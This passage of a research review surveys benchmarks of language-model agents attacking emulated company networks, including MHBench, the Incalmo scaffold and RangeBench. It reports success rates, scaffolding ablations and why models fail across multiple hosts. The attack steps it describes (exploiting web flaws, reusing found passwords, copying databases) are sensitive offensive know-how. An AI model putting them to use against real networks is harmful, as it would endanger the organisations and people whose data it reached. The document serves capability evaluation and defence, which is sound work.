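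AEGIS found weaknesses that the organisers had not intended, including open ports, default passwords and overly permissive firewall rules. This is the best evidence from these studies that a system built on language models can find small problems across a network. But the paper doesn't report how many there were or whether an ordinary scanner would have detected them.

The 75 defenders who returned usable questionnaires rated the AEGIS scenarios and the experts' scenarios about the same for learning, engagement, believability and challenge. Preparing the two expert scenarios had taken up to 30 person-months, so AEGIS could save organisers a lot of work. The ratings do not measure how many of the network's attack paths AEGIS found, because defenders can learn as much from a simple path as from a complex one.

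### Comparisons with scanners, graph tools and experts

No published study appears to have given a language model, a signature scanner and a graph tool the same network and compared the paths they found. Tulla and colleagues argue that their chains offer information scanning cannot provide, but they did not run a scanner on their networks. Stevanovic and Wachter connected MulVAL to an agent but evaluated only the graphs, which covered an average of 53.7% of the flaw types each exercise required.

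The closest thing to a comparison with a graph tool is in *Toward Human-Aware Active Directory Defense with Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Nguyen and Vu, 2026). Nguyen and Vu had Mixtral-8×7B, an older open-weight model, turn ten questions about a directory into queries for a BloodHound-style graph. They took the questions from tests in *OCCULT* (2025), which Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues developed at the research organisation MITRE. Nguyen and Vu ran each query on five synthetic directories with at most 100 nodes and compared the results with those of a correct query.

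The model's queries gave a correct answer 34% of the time, and 42% after additional training on examples. The standard was lenient, counting an answer as correct if it included at least half of the right accounts or computers. Some queries ran without an error but gave misleading results. When asked for the domain administrators, the model sometimes searched for names containing those words instead of following group membership, so it missed accounts that had the same power through a group within a group. An intruder or defender relying on that answer would miss every path through those accounts.

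The graph database did the searching in this test, so the test measured whether a model could operate a graph tool, not whether it could replace one. A current model would probably score much higher than Mixtral, but the comparison still could not reveal a path that the graph tool misses, because the tool's output defines the correct answer.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) instead compares attack graphs drawn by models with those drawn by human experts. In five exercises, the models' graphs contained 70% to 90% of the key nodes in the experts' graphs. The models often left out stages such as reconnaissance and the final report. Those omissions would not stop an attack from working, but a missing node in the middle of a path would. At least some of the exercises were simple. In one, all the models found a mismatched security certificate on a website. High agreement on problems of this size is weak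 evidence of how models would perform on a network of 50 hosts.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

Few desk tests cover whole networks, and many other benchmarks for penetration testing by language models have the same gap. Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues (2025) reviewed these benchmarks in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*. Many consist of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Others target single machines or isolated services. Missotten and colleagues call for more attention to how company networks are segmented into zones with restricted connections between them, to logins that work on many machines through a shared directory, and to lateral movement.

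The review compared six prominent benchmarks with the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Two had no lateral movement, and in the other four it made up 6% to 11% of the coverage. The review contrasts this with an estimate that attackers spend about 80% of their time on lateral movement. That estimate comes from a security company's 2016 white paper, which is no longer available online, so it is weak evidence for the exact share, but the gap in coverage is clear without it.

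The review rates MHBench, which Missotten and colleagues credit to Singer's group, as one of the more realistic benchmarks. Its ten networks have 25 to 50 hosts each, but none includes Windows, which most companies use to manage their accounts. Newer ranges, including those that Jiang and colleagues built, have added more tests with several hosts.

Combining vulnerabilities can be difficult even on a single target. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 penetration-testing systems on the same web challenges. Only 16.67% of attempts completed the chain on challenges that required several vulnerabilities. The others either missed a vulnerability or failed to combine the ones they had found. The main experiments used DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, so stronger models might do better. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft from a company that tests AI systems, notes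 that leading models score close to the maximum on existing benchmarks and argues that isolated tasks miss the dependencies between the steps of a real campaign.

Kouremetis and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 90% of the questions correctly in their multiple-choice tests of attack knowledge. Such tests are even less direct evidence of whether models can find attack paths, because a model can know what lateral movement is without recognising that a password from one server also works on another.

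The fictional company with three servers shows why results on single hosts don't predict results on networks. Suppose an evaluator turned each server into a separate test. On the web server, the agent could find the old configuration file and read the password, but would have nowhere to use it. The file server test would be trivial if the evaluator supplied the password and perhaps impossible otherwise. The database would refuse every connection. The agent's scores would be almost no help in predicting whether it could find the path, because the path depends on relations between the servers that none of the tests includes.

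An agent also needs more memory and attention in a larger network. Missotten and colleagues point out that an agent that finds a password must keep it and recognise its value many steps later. In a single-host puzzle, nearly everything the agent finds concerns the same target, and a solution is certain to exist. In a company network, the agent has to decide which of many hosts to examine next, and most of what it finds doesn't help the attack.

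Longer paths give an agent more chances to fail. As a rough estimate, an agent that could take over 90% of hosts in separate tests would complete a given path through five hosts 59% of the time, if its chances on each host were independent. The real rate could be much lower because the agent also has to find the connections between hosts, or higher if the network offers several routes to the goal.

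## Experiments on planning and execution in emulated networks

An emulated network runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines, so an agent attacking one has to carry out each step as well as plan it. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (Singer, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced MHBench, a benchmark of ten such networks, and measured how far language models got in attacking them. The researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University and at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They have since revised and retitled the paper, and the benchmark now has 40 networks. Anthropic has also run newer models on nine of the networks, and the results help show which of the original conclusions still hold.

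### Ten networks without defenders

One of the ten networks is based on the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit bureau Equifax, and another is based on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline company. The other eight follow common company layouts or designs from earlier research.

| Network | Hosts | How the hosts relate | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 50 | One of two web servers holds passwords for 48 databases | Copy the data from every database |
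| Colonial Pipeline | 45 | Two office networks and one that controls machinery | Control the hosts that operate physical devices |
| Enterprise A | 30 | Web servers, employee machines and databases in three separate networks | Copy the data from the databases |
| Enterprise B | 40 | Like Enterprise A, with a second employee network and more exploits needed | Copy the data from the databases |
| Chain (two versions) | 25 | Each host holds a password for one other host | Copy a file from every host |
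| Star (two versions) | 25 | All hosts share one network and have flaws that work remotely | Copy a file from every host |
| Dumbbell (two versions) | 30 | Each web server holds the password for a different database | Copy the data from the databases |

In the harder versions of the chain, star and dumbbell networks, the attacker also needs administrator rights to read the data. All the vulnerabilities are publicly known, and no defender watches the networks, so the attacker loses only time by making noisy or repeated attempts.

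MHBench contains paths in which a password found on one host gives access to another, the same kind of link as the old configuration file in the fictional company. A scanner that checks one host at a time would not detect these paths in full. But attackers enter the Equifax network through a well-known flaw in Apache Struts, a web application framework, and any current scanner would report that flaw as critical. An administrator who fixed only the scanner's top finding would block that path.

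The attack graphs have between 125 and 246 states, which makes the attack paths seem longer than they are. The graph for the Equifax network has 246 states, or about five for each of its 48 databases, and an attacker who has stolen the data from one database can repeat the same steps on the others.

Peng and colleagues treat these ten networks as the representative benchmark for attacks across several hosts. They note that such networks are fairly expensive to build and maintain, which may be why so few exist.

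### Models with only a command line

In the first experiments, each model worked from a machine with the usual penetration-testing tools installed. The prompt gave the goal and the range of addresses visible from outside. A program ran the model's commands and returned the output. Three models made five attempts at each network. The researchers also tried PentestGPT, which suggests steps to a person, and typed its commands themselves. They could not test OpenAI's o1 because a safeguard stopped it from carrying out attacks.

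No model completed an attack end to end on any network. The models' best attempts reached 1% to 30% of the states in the attack graph, and reconnaissance was the only part they did reliably. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.5 stole a single file out of 25 on one of the chains. In the May 2025 revision, the best partial result was 11 of 25 files in one network.

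To find out why the models failed, Singer and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each network and compared it with the logs. They focused on the Equifax network and the easier chain, where the models had done best. Between 47% and 90% of the commands were irrelevant, and between 6% and 41% were implemented incorrectly, such as an exploit with a mistake in it. The paper describes the second range as a share of the relevant tasks in one place and of all tasks in another, so it is unclear how often the models chose a relevant task but got the command wrong.

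The label "irrelevant" is also harsh. The researchers applied it when a command's tool and host did not appear in the reference solution, after checking by hand for alternative solutions. Their examples include guessing passwords and looking for misconfigured files, but looking for misconfigured files is how somebody would find the old file on the fictional company's web server. An intruder who doesn't know the network has to look in many places that turn out to be empty, so even a skilled human tester would run many commands that count as irrelevant. Without a figure for human testers, the 90% could reflect either poor judgement or ordinary exploration.

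Some of the logs are less ambiguous. PentestGPT never ran more than six commands before stopping, and once recommended finding vulnerabilities without suggesting how. An agent called CAI found the web servers, ran three unrelated exploits and stopped. Claude Sonnet 4 broke into some hosts but often reran the exploit to run another command there, instead of setting up a lasting connection, so on a path through several hosts each new step depended on all the earlier exploits working again.

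Long output may also have made planning harder. In one attempt on Enterprise A, Sonnet 4 ran 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens of text. One command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think contexts like this made it hard for models to keep to a plan, though reading logs cannot establish the cause.

### How Incalmo divides the work

Incalmo is a scaffold that handles most of the detailed work for the model. The model chooses among five high-level actions: scan a network, search a host for information, move to another host, gain higher privileges on a host, and copy data out. It writes these choices as short programs, so it can request the same action for all 48 databases at once. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result.

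Separate services keep track of the attack. One stores a structured record of the hosts, services and passwords found so far, which the model can query instead of searching through old output. Another uses this record to list possible attack paths to a chosen host. It tries the combinations by brute force, which Singer and colleagues found fast enough for networks with hundreds of nodes. A third maintains the connections to captured hosts.

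For example, in one run on the Equifax network, Sonnet 4 ordered a scan, which found two vulnerable web servers. It took over one and got no further, so it took over the other and ordered a search, which found the database passwords. It then ordered moves to the databases, and Incalmo found that it could extract the data by first copying it to a web server. Incalmo can extract the data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes.

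With Incalmo, models had some success in nine of the ten networks and full success in five. In a June 2025 summary, Anthropic reported that all six models tested had at least partial success on the Equifax network. In a later round, each of ten models succeeded in six to nine networks. Small models alone achieved full success in five networks, while larger models working from a command line did not achieve it in any.

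These results are easy to overinterpret because the model mainly decides what to do next and where. Incalmo finds much of what the attack needs and carries out nearly all of the steps, and the attack-graph service can work out some of the links between them. When the model orders a search, a fixed program looks through common directories for passwords and data. When it orders a move, another program looks up an exploit that matches the target's vulnerabilities. The first version of Incalmo had only five exploits, and Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind.

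### Removing parts of Incalmo

Singer and colleagues ran several ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure how much it contributes.

| Change | What the models still had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the five high-level actions | 19 ready-made smaller actions, plus the state and attack-graph services | None of ten models met any goal in any of ten networks |
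| Remove the model's access to the two services | The five actions, carried out by software that still used the services | Each model succeeded in one to five fewer networks |
| Have Sonnet 3.5 carry out all five actions | The services, and up to ten exchanges per action | No success in the three networks tested |
| Have Sonnet 3.5 carry out only the moves between hosts | Ordinary software for the other four actions | Some success in all three networks |

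These models seem to have been able to plan a path made of a few large steps but not one made of many small ones. In the ablation, the 19 smaller actions included working exploits, so the models did not have to write any, but they still had to put many small actions in the right order and aim each at the right host. They failed everywhere. The first row could be read as showing that the models could plan an attack but could not write the commands for it, and the ablation only partly supports that reading. Anthropic took a similar view in 2026, when it compared older and newer models on the Equifax network and suggested that Sonnet 3.5 had the strategic reasoning but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems by itself.

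Small error rates compound over these steps, as they do over a path through several hosts. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time would complete all ten about 60% of the time if it never corrected a mistake. Using reliable software to carry out each action removes most of the points where an attack can fail.

The last two rows are more direct evidence about execution. Sonnet 3.5 could move between hosts when reliable software did everything else, but it could not handle all five actions together. Singer and colleagues list four actions at which the model showed promise: moving, scanning, gaining rights and copying data. The list omits searching a host for information, the action most like noticing an old password in a forgotten file. Three networks and one model from 2024 are too little evidence to establish a general weakness, but these experiments don't show that a model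 could replace the fixed program that searched for passwords.

The experiment on the services probably understates the value of memory, because the software that carried out the model's actions still used the record when the model could not. The experiment also removed the record of the network and the list of possible paths together, so it does not show how much the model benefited from help remembering facts and how much from help connecting them. Models with access to the services did not always use them well. In many attempts, the model stopped after reaching one goal, although a query would have shown it further paths. In another, the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 infected all 15 web servers in a dumbbell network twice and lost 35 minutes.

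### The missed connection in Enterprise B

Enterprise B was the only one of the original ten networks where no model got any data, even with Incalmo. Its web servers are in one section, its employee machines in two others, and its databases in a fourth. A scan from outside reveals the vulnerable web servers, but the attacker has to scan again from a host inside the network to find the weakness further in.

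The models did not make this connection. Singer and colleagues found the same problem when they extended the test to 40 networks. Incalmo failed in three, all of which required both an external and an internal scan, for example to find a vulnerable server that managed databases. The researchers concluded that the models did not seem to understand that scans from different places can give different results.

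The fictional company would pose the same difficulty. Its firewall lets only the file server connect to the database, so a scan from the internet does not show the database. An agent that treated its first scan as a complete map could use the old password to take over the file server and then conclude that nothing was left to attack. To find the last step, it has to realise that controlling the file server lets it see more of the network.

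In Enterprise B, the models failed to see that a new foothold was a reason to scan again. Incalmo already had an action for scanning, so the cause was not a missing tool or a mistyped command. Singer and colleagues suggest adding network sections and access rules to the attack-graph service, which would probably help. MulVAL already had a rule for a similar purpose in 2005. But this change would make Incalmo better at finding such paths without showing that the model itself had improved.

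### What best-of-five scoring hides

Singer and colleagues count a network as a success if the system reaches at least one goal in at least one of five attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. A system that succeeds in 20% of attempts would pass 67% of the time, and one that succeeds in 13% would pass about half the time.

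The figure of nine networks out of ten is even more generous, because it takes the best result from any model. Six models each tried every network five times, for a total of 30 attempts per network. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of success, there would be a 79% chance that at least one succeeded.

The later version of the paper also combines the data from different attempts. If one attempt copies half of the files and another copies the other half, the network counts as completely taken.

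Incalmo with Sonnet 4 reached at least one goal in 37 of the 40 networks, and in 28 of those it did so in all five attempts. Best-of-five scoring therefore does little to exaggerate how often Incalmo reaches at least one goal. But even counting every goal reached in any of the five attempts, Incalmo reached all the goals in only nine networks and at least half of them in 21. A defender who used it to list all the attack paths in a network would miss many.

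Best of five is a reasonable measure for a company that tests its own network, because each attempt costs at most about $15 and any path it finds is useful. It is less suitable for an intruder, because in a network with defenders the first failed attempt might raise an alarm and prevent the other four.

### Newer models without Incalmo

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reported results on nine of these networks. Because the models had improved, Anthropic left out Incalmo and gave them an ordinary command line with standard tools. At least one model reached a goal in four of the nine networks. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model to succeed on the dumbbell networks under these conditions. Anthropic concluded that specialised scaffolds become less necessary as models improve.

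Its 2026 comparison on the Equifax network shows that a newer model could reach the databases without Incalmo. Sonnet 3.5 with a command line searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped without scanning the target network. With Incalmo, the same model copied the data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 with only a command line identified the web application, recalled its flaw and wrote a working exploit. It then found login details on the web server, linked them to the databases and used them to reach the databases through that server.

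Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, the model can copy all of the simulated personal data. But Anthropic's step-by-step comparison lists "2+ database files" for Sonnet 4.5, so it is unclear whether both successful attempts copied everything. Copying any remaining files would mostly have meant repeating earlier steps.

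Training data may have made this network easier, since public reports describe the Equifax breach in detail, including the flaw that let the attackers in. Singer and colleagues also warn that developers may train future models on MHBench once it is public. Sonnet 4.5's success on the dumbbell networks is better evidence of general skill because those networks do not copy a particular incident, although the entry point is again a vulnerable version of Apache Struts.

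### Whether the scaffold or the model matters more

Singer and colleagues argued that the right abstractions matter more than the size of the model. In *Research* (2025), an article for the trade magazine Campus Technology, they say that "abstraction, planning structure, and task delegation mattered more." Their best evidence comes from running the same model with two scaffolds. In one of them, ExpertPromptShell, the strongest earlier system they tested, the model writes its own commands.

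| Model | Scaffold | Networks with some success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ExpertPromptShell | 3 of 40 | Singer and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Incalmo | 37 of 40 | Singer and colleagues |
| Ten models from 2024 and 2025 | Incalmo | 6 to 9 of 10 for each model | Singer and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Command line | At most 4 of 9 | Anthropic |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the scaffold made an enormous difference to Sonnet 4, but part of that difference came from the exploits and search programs that Incalmo supplied, rather than from better organisation of the model's own work. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) raises a similar objection to MHBench. It says the benchmark correctly identifies models' trouble with command lines but then tries to get around it with a layer that turns intentions into commands. The paper's own test requires agents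 to write their commands and recover from errors without such a layer. Allowing any scaffold an intruder could build is better for measuring what an intruder could achieve, while supplying as little as possible is better for measuring what the model itself can do.

Anthropic's results are strong evidence that the model matters too, since Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on the Equifax network where Sonnet 3.5 had failed with the same kind of command line. The improvement may come from general progress rather than anything specific to hacking. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) points out that agents in software engineering and web navigation have had similar trouble keeping a coherent strategy over many steps and deciding when to change it.

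In late 2025, however, the newer model still performed worse than the older ones that used Incalmo. Sonnet 4.5 with a command line made no meaningful progress on five of nine networks, while even the weakest of the ten models with Incalmo had some success on six of ten. Anthropic's comparison does not include Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo, so it does not show whether a better model still gains much from the scaffold. To test this, researchers would also need to hold more of the setup constant. *Cochise* (2026) provides a deliberately minimal scaffold for this purpose, which lets researchers swap models and record every attempt in the same format.

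Several of the original conclusions are out of date. Models can now reliably do more than reconnaissance, and they no longer need high-level actions to attack a network of 50 hosts. Singer and colleagues' claim that abstraction matters more than model size still holds for the models they compared, but it did not show how quickly newer models would manage without the abstraction. Sonnet 4.5's failures on five networks also date from 2025 and do not establish a limit for current models. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has since found that newer models continue to make progress on other ranges as it raises the limit to 100 million tokens per attempt.

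The diagnosis from Enterprise B is harder to update for newer models. Anthropic scored models by the number of goals they reached, so its results do not show whether newer models have learned to scan again after gaining a foothold.

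## Experiments on path length and network size

The networks in MHBench differ in several ways, so a failure on one of them could come from the length of the path, the number of hosts or the kind of weakness. In August 2026, Jiang and colleagues published RangeBench, a benchmark that varies these conditions separately. Their system, RangeFactory, built 287 attack paths of three steps each and placed every path in four networks, with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible hosts, for a total of 1,148 ranges.

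Each network has three zones: one that faces the internet, an internal one for applications and one for data. Each zone has one vulnerable host on the path, and an attacker can reach the next zone only after taking over that host.

### Why a plausible path may not work

RangeFactory starts from ready-made environments that each contain one publicly known vulnerability. One agent attacks the environment using public instructions. Another agent then uses that access to test what an intruder could do next, such as run commands, read files, obtain a password or connect to another network. The system records a capability as a postcondition only if a test confirms it. The process worked for 239 of 257 environments, covering 122 products, with vulnerabilities disclosed between 2010 and 2026.

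To find out how much this testing helps, Jiang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the three vulnerabilities for a path. They built 200 networks with each method and gave an agent the working attack procedures.

| How the system chose the vulnerabilities | Network worked as designed | Agent completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| By matching descriptions of vulnerabilities and services | 91.0% | 13.5% |
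| By matching tested capabilities | 94.0% | 43.5% |
| By tested capabilities and known runtime requirements | 95.0% | 60.0% |

In almost all the networks, the hosts and services were running and connected. The methods differed in how often the attacks worked one after another. A runtime requirement is something a particular attack procedure needs to run, such as a way to deliver a file to the target.

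In the fictional company with three servers, for example, a file containing a password seems to open a path to any service that asks for one. The path works only if the password is still valid, the service accepts connections from the attacker's position, and the account has permission to log in. A description of the file would include none of these facts.

The 13.5% result is a reason to be cautious about desk tests, in which nobody runs the proposed path. A capable model would probably interpret the descriptions more accurately than this matching method did, so its paths might work more often, but it would still lack any facts that the descriptions leave out.

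However, a failed attack doesn't prove that the path was impossible. Of the 200 networks built with the fullest method, 190 passed the initial checks, and the agent completed 89 of those on its first attempt. Of the 101 failures, the system attributed 77 to the agent's execution and 24 to a conflict between the steps. Retries raised the total to 120. In a separate check, Kimi-K3 completed 12 of 150 paths that the original agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had failed. The true share of working paths is therefore somewhat above 60%, but the large differences between the methods are unlikely to come from the agent, since all four methods had the same testing budget.

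### Success at each step

Jiang and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and three models from Chinese developers, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model had one attempt per range and condition, limited to 300 turns and one hour. In the main condition, the prompt gave the network layout, the vulnerable services, their CVE numbers and any passwords needed, but no exploit code or instructions.

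| Model | Took over the first host | Completed all three steps | Completed the path after taking the first host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

Kimi-K3 completed the first step in 73.8% of runs, the second in 64.2%, and the third in 55.7%. It therefore had an 87.0% chance of continuing from the first host to the second, and an 86.8% chance of continuing from the second to the third. These rates suggest a steady chance of failure at each move from one host to the next. If the model had been losing track of the attack as it went on, the second rate should have been lower.

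Kimi-K3 had its lowest success rate, 73.8%, at the first step, possibly because the ranges are not equally difficult. Suppose the model has no chance on 15% of the ranges and an 87% chance at each step on the rest. It would then complete one, two and three steps in 74.0%, 64.3% and 56.0% of runs, all within 0.3 percentage points of the measured figures. In that case, the success rate would rise after the first step because runs on the impossible ranges had already failed, not because the model had improved.

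The data can't establish that this happened. Jiang and colleagues note that separating the effect of harder exploits from that of lost state would require runs that start from a standard foothold. For example, slightly easier vulnerabilities in the third zone could hide a decline in the model's memory. The time limit would exaggerate such a decline, because an agent has less time left for later steps.

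A similar problem has come up in research on other long tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so 50% would become 25%. Ord withdrew this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the chance of failure falls as a task continues. But Ord had already pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the chance of failure appear to fall.

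Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the usual curves of success against task length cannot show whether the risk of failure falls, stays constant or rises within each task, because all three can produce the same curve. One way to learn more is to repeat each task and record how far every attempt gets. Jiang and colleagues later ran Kimi-K3 twice on each range in the main condition, so their data might allow such a test, but they did not report one.

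Zhao also found that a step can become harder just because it belongs to a longer task. The model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains of simple calculations eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to network attacks. RangeBench cannot be used to test whether the first step would be harder in a 30-step path, because all its paths have three steps.

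### How failures compound

If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, an agent completes a path of n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 66% | 25% | 1% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 19% |
| 98% | 94% | 82% | 52% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 72% |

The last column uses 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network mentioned earlier. At 95% per step, an agent would complete all 32 about one time in five. Small improvements in reliability have a large effect on long paths, and raising the rate to 99% would nearly quadruple that chance. Kimi-K3's 87% can't be used to predict its result on another range, though, because the size of a step differs between ranges. Taking over one host in RangeBench may involve several steps that other evaluators count separately.

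The assumption that one failure ends the attack doesn't hold if the agent can retry. If an agent could try each step twice, and the second attempt were independent of the first, its success per step would rise from 95% to 99.75%, and it would complete 32 steps 92% of the time. But some failures will recur however often the agent tries, for instance because it doesn't know how a service works. If half of the failures were of this kind, the agent would complete all 32 steps only 44% of the time, even with unlimited retries.

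RangeFactory attributes 77 failures to the agent's execution. Another 100 turns without guidance recovered 14 of them, but retries recovered 31 when a separate agent first diagnosed the failure.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own mistakes, and that larger models without a separate reasoning stage had the same problem. An agent that misreads a scan might therefore do worse on the following steps than one that starts from the same position without that mistake in its context.

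The net result of these effects seems to vary between models. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 attempts by ten models, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, it succeeded on 22.2%, compared with the 33.0% the formula predicted. The paper concludes that reliability falls faster than the formula predicts. But the average over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, a smaller drop than the formula would give if applied to that average (to 34%). Averaging over models of different ability explains some of this gap, but the average still gives little support to a general rule that agents do worse than the formula predicts.

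### Adding hosts that are not on the path

The four versions of each RangeBench network have the same attack path. The larger ones only add hosts that play no part in it.

| Model | Success, 7 hosts | Success, 50 hosts | Median tool calls | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 50.2% | 104 → 177 | 33 → 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 36.0% | 110 → 189 | 34 → 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 30.6% | 114 → 198 | 36 → 64 |
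| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% | 19.2% | 70 → 106 | 19 → 35 |

Success fell by about ten percentage points for every model from the smallest network to the largest, while tool calls rose by 51% to 74%. That drop cut Kimi-K3's successes by a sixth and GPT-5.6-Luna's by a third. Jiang and colleagues calculate very cautious error bounds on the change in success, which for Kimi-K3 run from a fall of 26.6 points to a rise of 5.4. A real decline is still likely, because success fell for all four models at each of the three increases in size.

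These runs used the main condition, in which the prompt named the vulnerable services. The agents could have ignored the other hosts, but they made many more calls in the larger networks. The experiment therefore measures how much irrelevant hosts distract an agent that already knows its targets. The effect could be larger for an agent that has to search for them, but Jiang and colleagues do not report the effect of network size for that condition.

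The one-hour time limit probably accounts for part of the decline. In the largest networks, three of the models had median times of 57 to 64 minutes, including some delays that did not count towards the limit. Many of these runs must have ended at or near the limit, and some might have succeeded with more time. An intruder may have days to work with if the network has no active defenders.

### Finding weaknesses and following a known path

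The largest differences in RangeBench came from the information in the prompt.

| Model | Entry address and goal only | Network layout added | Services, CVE numbers and passwords also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

Information about the network's layout helped the models only a little, but information about the weaknesses of the hosts on the path, together with the passwords, more than doubled every model's success.

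The extra information helped agents both break into the network and complete the path once inside. In the Kimi-K3 runs that Jiang and colleagues kept for analysis, the model took over the first host in 46.3% of runs with the least information and 73.7% with the most. Of the runs in which it took over the first host, it completed the path in about a third with the least information and three quarters with the most. Finding the next weakness was therefore a serious obstacle even for an agent that already controlled one host.

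This comparison is the best evidence in RangeBench on the difference between noticing weaknesses and carrying out an attack. Agents given the weaknesses and passwords still failed often, which suggests trouble with execution. Agents that had to find them failed much more often. But the prompt gave several kinds of information at once, so the results do not show how much of the difference in failure rates came from having to identify a vulnerable service, find a password or connect the two.

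The weaknesses in RangeBench also all have CVE numbers, so they are a poor match for the old configuration file in the fictional company. A company that gave an agent its scan results might provide much of the information in the fullest prompt. In *PentestEval*, older models had more trouble without CVE numbers, so agents may do even worse at noticing weak signals, but RangeBench does not test this.

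*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a test. It used eight networks with 156 internal hosts, 113 of them decoys, and gave agents 500 steps and two hours per attempt. GPT-5.5 reached 31.7% of the targets with only an entry address, and 46.3% with specific hints, such as CVE numbers and the locations of leaked passwords. This is a smaller gain than Kimi-K3's in RangeBench. A stronger model may need less help, but the two scores aren't directly comparable, because AgentCyberRange gave credit for each target and RangeBench requires the whole path.

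One path in these networks required the attacker to take over a company wiki, search its pages for a password to the company's code repository, and study the code there to find a flaw in another application. No agent completed this path when given only an entry address. Agents broke into the wiki but did not search it systematically. Liu and colleagues also found that agents wasted many steps on hosts without a usable weakness.

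GPT-5.5 did make this kind of connection in another network, where it found an administrator's login in a database on one host, used it on a website in the next part of the network, and later reused a key to gain full control of that host. So the model could link a password on one host to a service on another, at least when the password was somewhere it had decided to search.

### Familiarity with public vulnerabilities

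A CVE number may also help because the model has read about the vulnerability during training. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such familiarity may explain part of the gain from the fullest prompt. A CVE number could lead the model to recall an entire published attack, whereas the location of an old configuration file would only tell it where to look.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether models do worse on newer vulnerabilities. *CVE-Factory* (2026), one of the two sources of RangeBench's vulnerabilities, tested models on repairing vulnerable software. Nearly all did worse on vulnerabilities published after the model's release. The paper attributes this mainly to the models' familiarity with the older software, rather than to memorised repairs. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) had an agent trigger known flaws in Linux without internet access, and the agent's success did not depend on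 whether a flaw became public before or after the model's training data ended.

Familiarity may matter less to intruders, who can look up published attacks. For example, Tung and colleagues' system used a published exploit for a vulnerability disclosed only five months earlier. But searching the web would not help an agent notice a password in a company's old file, because no website would describe it.

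### Limits of the ranges

Every path in RangeBench is a straight line, so any step the agent cannot complete stops it. Real networks often offer several routes. If an agent had two independent routes, each with Kimi-K3's 55.7% chance of success, it would reach the goal 80% of the time. A real network can also be harder, since it may have defenders or no complete path. Like MHBench, RangeBench includes no Windows machines.

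RangeBench counts refusals as failures, which may have lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's score. Its typical run lasted 27 minutes and 86 tool calls, much less than the other models' runs. The paper doesn't report the number of refusals, so the runs could also be short because the model gave up early. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 attempts that Claude Opus 4.7 refused. Excluding refusals is better for estimating what a model could do without its safeguards, while counting them as failures is better for estimating what somebody could do with the model as released.

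Jiang and colleagues did not test any Claude or Gemini model, or the strongest models available in 2026. Kimi-K3's 55.7% is therefore not an upper limit for current models, even on three-step paths with a one-hour time limit.

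## Experiments on memory and state tracking

In RangeBench, every model did worse in larger networks, even though the prompt named the vulnerable services. Memory is one possible cause, because an agent in a larger network collects more text and might lose a password it found earlier. But an agent can also fail to use a password that is still in its prompt. The two failures can look the same in a log, but better memory would help only with the first.

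### Fifty hosts in one context window

An agent that collected 4,000 tokens of output from each of 50 hosts would have 200,000 tokens of text before it attacked anything. Several current models can accept all of it at once. *LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe, 2026) gives the limit for early agents as 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, enough for one or two of the 50 hosts.

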